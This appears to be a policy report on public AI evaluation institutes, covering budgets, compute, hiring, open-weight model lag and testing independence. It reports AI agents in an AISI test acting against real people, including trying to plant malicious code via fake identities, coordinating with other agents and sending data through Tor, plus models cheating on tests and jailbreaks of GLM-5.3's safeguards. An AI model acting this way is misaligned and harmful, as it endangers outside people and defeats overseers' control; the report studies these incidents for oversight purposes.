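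Irregular has proposed choosing the cap that gives the lowest cost per success. Suppose that under a low cap, attempts average $2 each and 2% succeed, so a success costs $100. Under a higher cap, attempts average $10 and 20% succeed, so a success costs $50. Under a still higher cap, attempts average $40 but only 25% succeed, so a success costs $160. The middle cap gives the lowest cost, which is a good estimate of what an attacker on a budget would pay. But that cap is too low for testing what the model can do at all, because a hostile state would be willing to pay $160.

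Evaluation is cheap today but may become expensive. At $1.20 per million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $1,200, so attempting fifty week-long tasks five times each would cost $300,000 for a single model, about 14 times as much as the capture-the-flag exercises. Falling prices will help evaluators, but they will also help attackers, so evaluators will have to keep raising their caps. AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and small institutes probably need that method more than AISI does.

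### Who has how much

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it as part of a package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, the new money would raise that to about £106 million a year.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The centre has also lost staff. Its director left within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and in November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

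Running the capture-the-flag exercises on 30 models would cost CAISSI at most $640,000, so it can afford to run tests. Staffing limits it more. If an expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 of them for a year and leave almost nothing for computing.

INESIA's resources are harder to isolate, because its four members employ the staff and pay the costs. One member, ANSSI, has more than 600 staff, but most work on ordinary cybersecurity. Inria's 13.5 million euro research programme is a better guide to what France spends on evaluating AI. Confiance.ai, whose budget averaged about 11 million euros a year, is the closest comparison for an IRT.

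| Body or programme | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year (about $88 million), with £120 million more announced | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | A small centre, without a permanent director |
| Inria's evaluation programme | €13.5 million in total | Researchers in public laboratories |
| Confiance.ai | About €11 million a year | Institute staff and engineers from partner companies |

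The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone in 2024, roughly 80 times AISI's current annual budget. Developers' spending has grown a great deal since. OpenAI used most of that computing for research, training and development, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether AISI can test a model, but it does show how easily a developer can outbid AISI for an engineer.

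### Public supercomputers

An institute that wants to host a model doesn't have to buy accelerators, because governments already own thousands of them.

| Resource | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | UK researchers who win time through public calls; AISI has priority |
| Jean Zay, near Paris | 1,456 Nvidia H100 accelerators in its latest extension, plus older ones | Academic and industrial teams doing open research, free of charge |
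| EuroHPC AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025, many with new or upgraded supercomputers | Start-ups, small companies and researchers in participating countries |
| NAIRR pilot, United States | A pool of government machines and donated cloud credits | US-based researchers and educators |

Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and DSIT (2026), AISI's parent ministry, lists it among the year's main achievements. It is more than large enough for inspecting models but rather small for building them. Each of its 5,448 chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights of the trillion-parameter model would fit on 11 of them, about 0.2% of the machine. The training run in the earlier example would occupy every chip for roughly three months, even if they all ran at the assumed speed without interruption.

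AISI has priority access to all of Britain's public AI computing programme, including future machines. It values all these computers together, not just its share of them, at over £1.5 billion. Its Engineering Playbook includes code for running the largest open-weight models on such machines, which is probably the clearest documented use of a public supercomputer for assurance.

The other machines have less of a record in this area. Jean Zay's best-known AI project is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained there in 2022. The AI Factories mainly help European companies develop products. Their middle tier of access offers up to 50,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run 16 accelerators for about 130 days. The EU expects the factories to cooperate with its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, so a company could in principle build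 a system in one programme and test it in the other. The American pilot made safe and trustworthy AI the theme of its first call in 2024, and the first 35 projects included work on AI safety and deepfake detection.

Public supercomputers suit planned research better than urgent testing. A team has to apply for time, wait for a decision and then queue, whereas AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Because hundreds of groups share each machine, a frontier lab would be unwise to put the weights of an unreleased model on it. The machines are mostly useful for studying models whose weights are already public, and for building and checking the tools that testers later use on closed models.

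### Hiring against the frontier labs

AISI's staff, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report. That is high for a civil servant, but many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. AISI pays more for senior posts, and advertised for a Chief Research Officer at £230,000 to £240,000.

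Company shares account for much of the gap. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 there was talk of a $900 billion valuation.

A hundred technical staff at the £145,000 pay ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year in salaries, or 22% of AISI's annual budget. Doubling their pay would cost another £14.5 million and narrow the gap with frontier labs, but those labs could still offer far more.

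The institute relies on attractions other than pay. Some recruits describe the job as a "tour of duty", and few other employers can offer the chance to test unreleased models alongside intelligence agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. It evidently has, but nobody outside the institute knows how many people it failed to hire or how many will stay.

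Hiring speed is another problem. British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit, through fair and open competition, and a candidate with several offers may not wait for the process to finish. AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the recruitment regulator, in 2024, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission allows time-limited exceptions, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* names AI as a field in which the service "simply struggles to recruit". With the commission's agreement, ministers can bring in specialists without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

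A two-year appointment is long enough to be useful but short for this work. AISI and its partner took five months, about a fifth of that time, to design, build and secure Zero Energy. If the person who built a test leaves soon afterwards, a successor has to learn the test's weaknesses from the documentation.

Seconding staff, as the IRTs do, avoids the pay problem. It works well there because the engineers Renault or Thales lends help test their own companies' components. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to AISI would have a conflict of interest, because they would be testing either their employer's model or a competitor's. Universities and intelligence agencies are safer lenders, but they have fewer people who have worked on frontier models. DSIT also brings in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme and has set up a team to find AI specialists for government.

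### Pooling between countries

The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, issued on 30 June 2026 and published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, commits the two governments to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange knowledge and expertise. AISI will work with the German AI Safety and Security Institute, and the statement allows for other partners and for the role of the EU's AI Office. It contains no commitment on money, computing or access to models.

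Britain's agreement with Australia in May also covers best practice and research findings. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) presents such partnerships as one way AISI shares its methods abroad. France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development in July, with some projects already in preparation, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

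Expertise is a sensible thing to pool first. Germany can rent accelerators from a cloud company within days, but it has no such quick way to get people who have spent three years learning how agents cheat in hacking tests or escape from sandboxes. A German researcher who spent six months at AISI would bring home knowledge that isn't written down anywhere. Exchanges favour the newer institute at the start, because one of AISI's hundred or so technical staff would have to teach instead of test.

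Sharing results saves money more directly. If ten institutes each spent $21,300 running the same exercises on the same model, nine of them would mostly be paying to confirm the first one's results. Instead, one institute could run the full set and publish its logs, and a second could repeat a tenth of the tasks to catch mistakes. On the week-long tasks, this arrangement would save the ten institutes about $2.7 million per model. It would also leave eight of them with no first-hand experience of the model, a drawback for those whose main purpose is to give their own governments expertise.

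Pooling computers makes the most sense for hosting, because a small country might need 16 accelerators for a few weeks a year. EuroHPC machines already serve users across borders, so European institutes would need only a reserved share, a quick way to claim it, and a secure section of the machine. Without the secure section, no developer would consider putting closed weights there.

Governments can pool access to a closed model only if the developer consents, and in practice the American government may have to consent as well. They need no such permission for an open-weight model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

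## Open-weight models as substitutes for closed ones

An institute without access to a closed model can download an open-weight one and study it instead. An institute with the hardware to host the model can inspect, fine-tune and retest it without asking the developer. The strategy assumes that the best open-weight model today is roughly as capable as the best closed model was some months ago, so studying it gives a delayed view of the frontier.

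Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. An institute could do about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

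Open-weight models are also worth testing in their own right, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### How long the delay is

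AISI ran two leading open-weight models on 70 of its short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The result was the same when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a larger set of tasks. On simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

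Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) applies a hacking-only version of this index to GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which scored at the level of Claude Fable 5.1.

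Two other sources used broader sets of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as hacking. *how far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks. For each one, it measures the time from when a closed model first passed a certain score to when an open-weight model did.

| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
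| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
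| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured delay depends a good deal on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. The delay grows by a day every day until the next big release reduces it, so estimates made on release day show the shortest delay.

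The gap also varies with the subject tested, but not consistently. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind overall than on hacking, whereas Epoch AI's figures, which come from different months and models, suggest a longer lag on hacking.

The gap between public and private benchmarks is probably the most important for an institute. The LessWrong analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models train on leaked questions or tune their models towards well-known tests. If so, public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Hosting errors could also explain the gap. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often avoid the developer's own servers and use another hosting company, which may run the model slightly wrong. This would lower open-weight models' scores mainly on private tests.

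Japan's AI Safety Institute found how large such errors can be when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and can score up to 16 points per task. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 at first, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that it had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, most of which affected how its software returned the model's earlier reasoning to the model, and the average rose to 8.34.

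Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22, so GLM-5.3 went from far behind it to clearly ahead. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the full set of tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, and that the institute could not say which of the three changes had caused the improvement. An institute that published only the first result would have told its government that the model was nearly harmless.

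These estimates all give the age of the closed model that an open-weight one has just matched, but governments would rather know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models probably lag the labs' internal models by longer than these estimates.

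### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The early results were useful to anyone preparing for the release, but the assessment doesn't show what an institute can learn from having the weights.

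On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 is worse at this than those models, but not that it is incapable of it, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 tasks.

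The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two most successful closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten. The network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the single success shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in.

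Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To test the American models, the institutes needed the safeguards switched off, which depended on their voluntary agreements with developers. Most other institutes could have tested Kimi K3 themselves, but to measure how far it trailed the American models, they would have had to rely on scores published by someone with better access.

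### Filtering the training data

AISI's October 2026 study of filtered protein models needed open weights because a tester has to train the model further, as an attacker would, to see whether the missing ability comes back. Protein models learn patterns in biological sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. AISI found that the filtering was selective, but fine-tuning might undo it, so a developer that publishes a filtered model's weights shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

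An earlier study of language models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), was more encouraging. The researchers removed material on biology with both harmless and harmful uses from the training text. The resulting models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because the models and data are so different. But an institute that had tested only language models could have given a protein-model developer bad advice, even though all the models were open.

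### What carries over to closed models

Of the work done on open-weight models, methods carry over best to closed ones. An institute can use open-weight models to develop a way of detecting cheating or translating activations into text, then try the same method when it gets access to a closed model. If the method fails on the closed model, the institute has lost some time but hasn't made a false claim about that model.

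The next best case for substitution is behaviour that recurs across developers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 cheated and broke instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. AISI had already found attempts to cheat in every model it examined, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. When models from several companies share a fault, it probably has a common cause, such as training that rewards models for finishing tasks, so it is reasonable to expect the same fault in a closed model that nobody outside its developer has tested. How often the fault will occur is harder to predict, because the rate in AISI's tests was nearly twice as high for some closed models as for others.

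If an open-weight model can break into a certain network, a closed model that is stronger at hacking probably can too, at least with its safeguards off, but the open-weight model's failure is little evidence about the closed one. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.2 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.3 achieved it on eight. A score that changes this much between two versions from one developer is a poor basis for estimating what another developer's model can do. A new ability can also appear from one generation to the next, as happened on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

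Open-weight models are poor substitutes for closed ones when it comes to safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.3 and of Anthropic's Claude models. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Safeguards also differ because developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts, while AISI points out that nobody can impose these measures on every copy of a downloaded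 model.

Nor can an open-weight model replace the records and interviews that reveal how a frontier lab trains, protects and uses its own models.

Direct tests of the whole inference from open-weight to closed models are hard to find. The closest is an experiment by Fasano and colleagues, who used the same attacks on open and closed models and got opposite results, but their aim was to compare safeguards. A proper test would start with findings from open-weight models, such as a method that detects cheating or a type of prompt that raises hacking scores. Researchers would record their predictions for a closed model, run the experiments on it and publish how often they were right. AISI is unusually well placed to do this because it works with both kinds of model, and the results would be even more useful to institutes that have only one kind.

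### If the releases stop

The strategy depends on a few companies continuing to give away expensive models. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks adds little to a delay of several months, but the next evaluation could take longer or end in a decision not to publish. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of some models. Epoch AI's data lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface, although Alibaba published the weights of a smaller model in the same series.

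Money may matter more than safety to the future of open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Governments could also intervene, though the United States debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

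If only the Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, institutes could switch to Amazon's Ergo and accept a delay of about six months. If every developer stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 458 days behind by 3 December 2027. Institutes could still use it to develop methods, but their results would be less and less informative about what current models can do. As a precaution, institutes could keep copies of the leading models, with the software and settings needed to run them. Storing a model takes far less hardware than running it.

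Developers can also publish a model's weights without publishing how they made it. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This limits what an institute can conclude from these models. For example, the flaws in ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included working exploits for some of them, and the Japanese institute could not tell whether it did.

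With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for the test questions. They can also remove part of the data, train the model again and see what changes, which is much better evidence of cause than comparing two companies' finished models. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Most retraining experiments will use small models, so an institute will still need the leading open-weight models to estimate what frontier models can do.

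## Independence, publication and accidents in testing

People may have good reason to doubt an institute's findings even if it has a model, enough computers and a sound method. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with American car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data and shares it with the public. The agency buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse to supply one or prepare a special one. The method is public, so a manufacturer that disputes a rating can repeat the test. The rating should not depend on who is president. The tests are also safe for the public, because a car that fails in a laboratory doesn't hurt anyone.

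In 2026 public testing of frontier models fell short on all these points.

### Changes at the American centre

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISSI, then called CAISI, but he lasted four days. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal battle. A Commerce official quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, mentioned only a decision to go in a different direction and gave no reason, which is compatible with MeriTalk's report.

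A director who comes from a frontier lab may have a conflict of interest. But most people who understand frontier models have worked at a frontier lab, and there are milder remedies than dismissal. AISI's chair, for example, sold his Anthropic shares. A director can also stay out of decisions about a former employer.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

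The centre kept testing models throughout, according to two sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It also kept some well-regarded researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The vacancy probably hurt the centre's influence more than its tests, because an acting director who also has an agency to run has little time to argue for publishing a report the White House would rather keep private.

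### When publication stopped

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and another security agency in charge, and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The pause probably began in the week after Trump signed the order.

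Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser as early as 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August.

Yet on 23 July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The centre also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released only in June. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), this material was missing from the centre's "latest evaluations", so the centre was still publishing some evaluations.

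The pause most likely covered reports on American companies' models but not reports on the hacking ability of Chinese ones. This is an inference, because the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. AISI would presumably have published its own Kimi K3 results anyway, which made a joint report easier to allow. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre in October, and a draft guide to measuring uplift was open for public comment.

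A selective record can mislead even if every report in it is accurate. Anyone who relied on the centre's reports from that summer would have learned about the weaknesses of Chinese models but very little about the American models that most American companies use.

Some secrecy is reasonable, but security is a poor reason to withhold a whole report rather than remove details from it. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network might also help an attacker. But AISI published its success rates, times and main caveats for Zero Energy without revealing a route through the network.

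The government's testing rules are also secret, so if a developer announces that its model has passed the government's tests, outsiders cannot tell how hard those tests were. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

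### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has already withheld reports, and critics worry that it could also alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry.

An informal arrangement is harder to scrutinise than a formal one. If the commerce secretary ordered a change to a report, Congress could ask for the order, but a phone call from a White House adviser may leave no record. Staff may also start to anticipate the adviser's wishes without being called.

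Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June partly support this argument. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government cut off foreign access, but according to Transformer, the test results had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. Derek Johnson of CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in July that the White House had since made the centre's work a key way to decide which models are a real jump in ability.

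Closer ties could well make the government use the centre's results more, but they give the public no extra reason to believe those results. Official statistics offer a partial model. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its jobs reports in advance, and the president's advisers see the figures only shortly before everyone else, so the advisers have little chance to change or delay them. But Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025 after a weak report.

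Congress could give the centre some protection by establishing it in law. A House committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence, and reports that the bill would also raise its authorised funding to $20 million. But the administration stopped the centre's reports without abolishing or defunding it, so a legal duty to publish, with a narrow exception for details that would help attackers, would address the problem more directly.

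### Conflicts of interest in Britain and France

AISI needs the goodwill of the companies it tests and does research with them. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also studied data poisoning with Anthropic and voice systems with the start-up ElevenLabs, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. AISI learns things from this work that it could not easily learn elsewhere, but as a result it may have to judge safeguards it helped to improve.

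AISI's published findings show little sign of deference to developers. In July it reported that every model it examined had tried to cheat. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So AISI can, at least sometimes, criticise a developer and keep access to its models. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI has softened or dropped other findings.

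Relying on goodwill also makes a loss of access hard to interpret. When Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, reporting pointed to the American government's restrictions as the reason. If a developer withdrew access soon after an embarrassing report and cited scheduling, AISI might never learn the real reason, and its staff would remember that when drafting the next report.

The conflict of interest in an IRT is different, because the companies that use the tools also help pay for them and vote on the institute's decisions. This conflict is less damaging while the results stay inside the consortium. Renault, for example, loses money if its weld-inspection system passes bad welds, so it has a strong reason to want an honest test.

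Even when people outside a project need a test result, a company has little to gain from publishing a failure that its customers, competitors and regulators can read. Confiance.ai's partners published methods and tools but no full set of test results, so the main risk is that partners withhold results rather than falsify them. Partners could agree before a test to publish the failure rate, whatever it turned out to be, without naming the product. Readers might still work out whose product a car system was, since Renault was the only carmaker among the founders.

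### The incident at AISI

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, records 19 such actions in 10 of the runs.

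In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful.

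| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the rates for Mythos 5 (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) is weak evidence that the models differ, because the runs were not independent and some agents used what others had left behind. The other five models had no incidents, but that is also weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each of these models had about nine. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would have about an 8% chance of completing nine without an incident.

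AISI's own choices contributed to this. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. This doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. But the actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran. Its description of the test as a "controlled evaluation" therefore overstates how much control it had.

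AISI handled the disclosure better than it had supervised the agents. It warned GitHub, where much of this happened, before publishing a technical report, and it also contacted others who were affected. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That seems unlikely here, because GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and the report makes AISI look careless. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, which has the expertise but already works with AISI as a contributor to Inspect.

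In August AISI announced three changes that it was already making:

- It would restrict which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and staff would have to justify any internet access.
- It would monitor tests as they run, with software that can flag or block actions outside the exercise.
- It would design each test on the assumption that a capable model may overstep, and check that the exercise has a permitted solution.

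AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 1 October it reported that it had recently made security changes and that some work remained.

The risk remains, and the September simulations suggest that a newer model can be more likely to behave this way than its predecessors. The November tests on Zero Energy still contained a set-up error, so extra checks do not catch every mistake. Tighter limits on internet access may also make a model look less capable than it is, because a real attacker has the whole internet. AISI could reduce this problem by keeping local copies of common tools, but an agent still could not look up an unusual one.

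### What smaller institutes can run safely

AISI's security team caught the problem because it was already monitoring the institute's network traffic. A university group with a few rented servers might instead have learned of it from a software maintainer's complaint.

Supervision takes people as well as software. The median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, so tests like this run through the night. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes between four and five staff working 37 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Automatic monitoring reduces the load, but someone still has to respond to alarms overnight.

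Specialist companies have had accidents too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems during security tests, and blamed a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. Johnson also reports a developer's account of incidents in an environment run by Irregular, along with related incidents involving other labs. One faulty environment can affect several developers' tests.

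An accident can also cause other evaluators to lose access. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its pre-release models for "several weeks" after the July incidents, and announced on 31 August that testing had resumed with new safeguards. Institutes that had no part in the incidents could have lost a test slot during the pause.

A small institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but in one respect they are riskier than closed models. If an agent runs on a closed model, the developer can see the requests and cut it off, whereas an institute that hosts the model itself is the only one monitoring the agent.

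A small institute should therefore start with exercises that have no internet connection. It can learn a good deal from these about how models write code, follow instructions and use tools. For hacking tests that need outside access, it would do better to send staff to work on AISI's tests than to build its own range. It should also have a way to stop every run at once, and practise using it before the first test.

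### Private and non-profit evaluators

Public institutes are not the only outsiders who test frontier models, and all of them depend on somebody.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Main conflict of interest | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | Needs developers' goodwill and does research with them | Voluntary, often before release | Frequent, mostly by its own choice |
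| CAISSI | American government | Also represents the industry's interests abroad; subject to political direction | Voluntary agreements | Model reports restricted since June 2026 |
| IRTs | The state and partner companies | Partners fund the tools and use them | Good for partners' systems, rare for frontier models | Methods and tools; few test results |
| METR (non-profit) | Mainly donors | Needs developers' goodwill | Voluntary and often brief | Depends on its agreements with developers |
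| Irregular (company) | Clients and investors | Developers are customers | By contract | Depends on the contract |

A private firm can hire quickly and pay well, but it risks losing a customer if its findings are too harsh. A non-profit funded by donations avoids this risk but still needs the developer to give it access. Public institutes have an advantage neither can match because, as AISI argued in 2024, a state body can use national security information in its tests, such as what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. But that information is often secret, so the tests that benefit most from it may be the hardest to publish.

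Findings are more convincing when evaluators with different funders agree, provided they worked separately. Suppose two evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If both rely on the same benchmark scores from the developer, and the scores don't reveal the fault, the second evaluator adds nothing. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 had this weakness because it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

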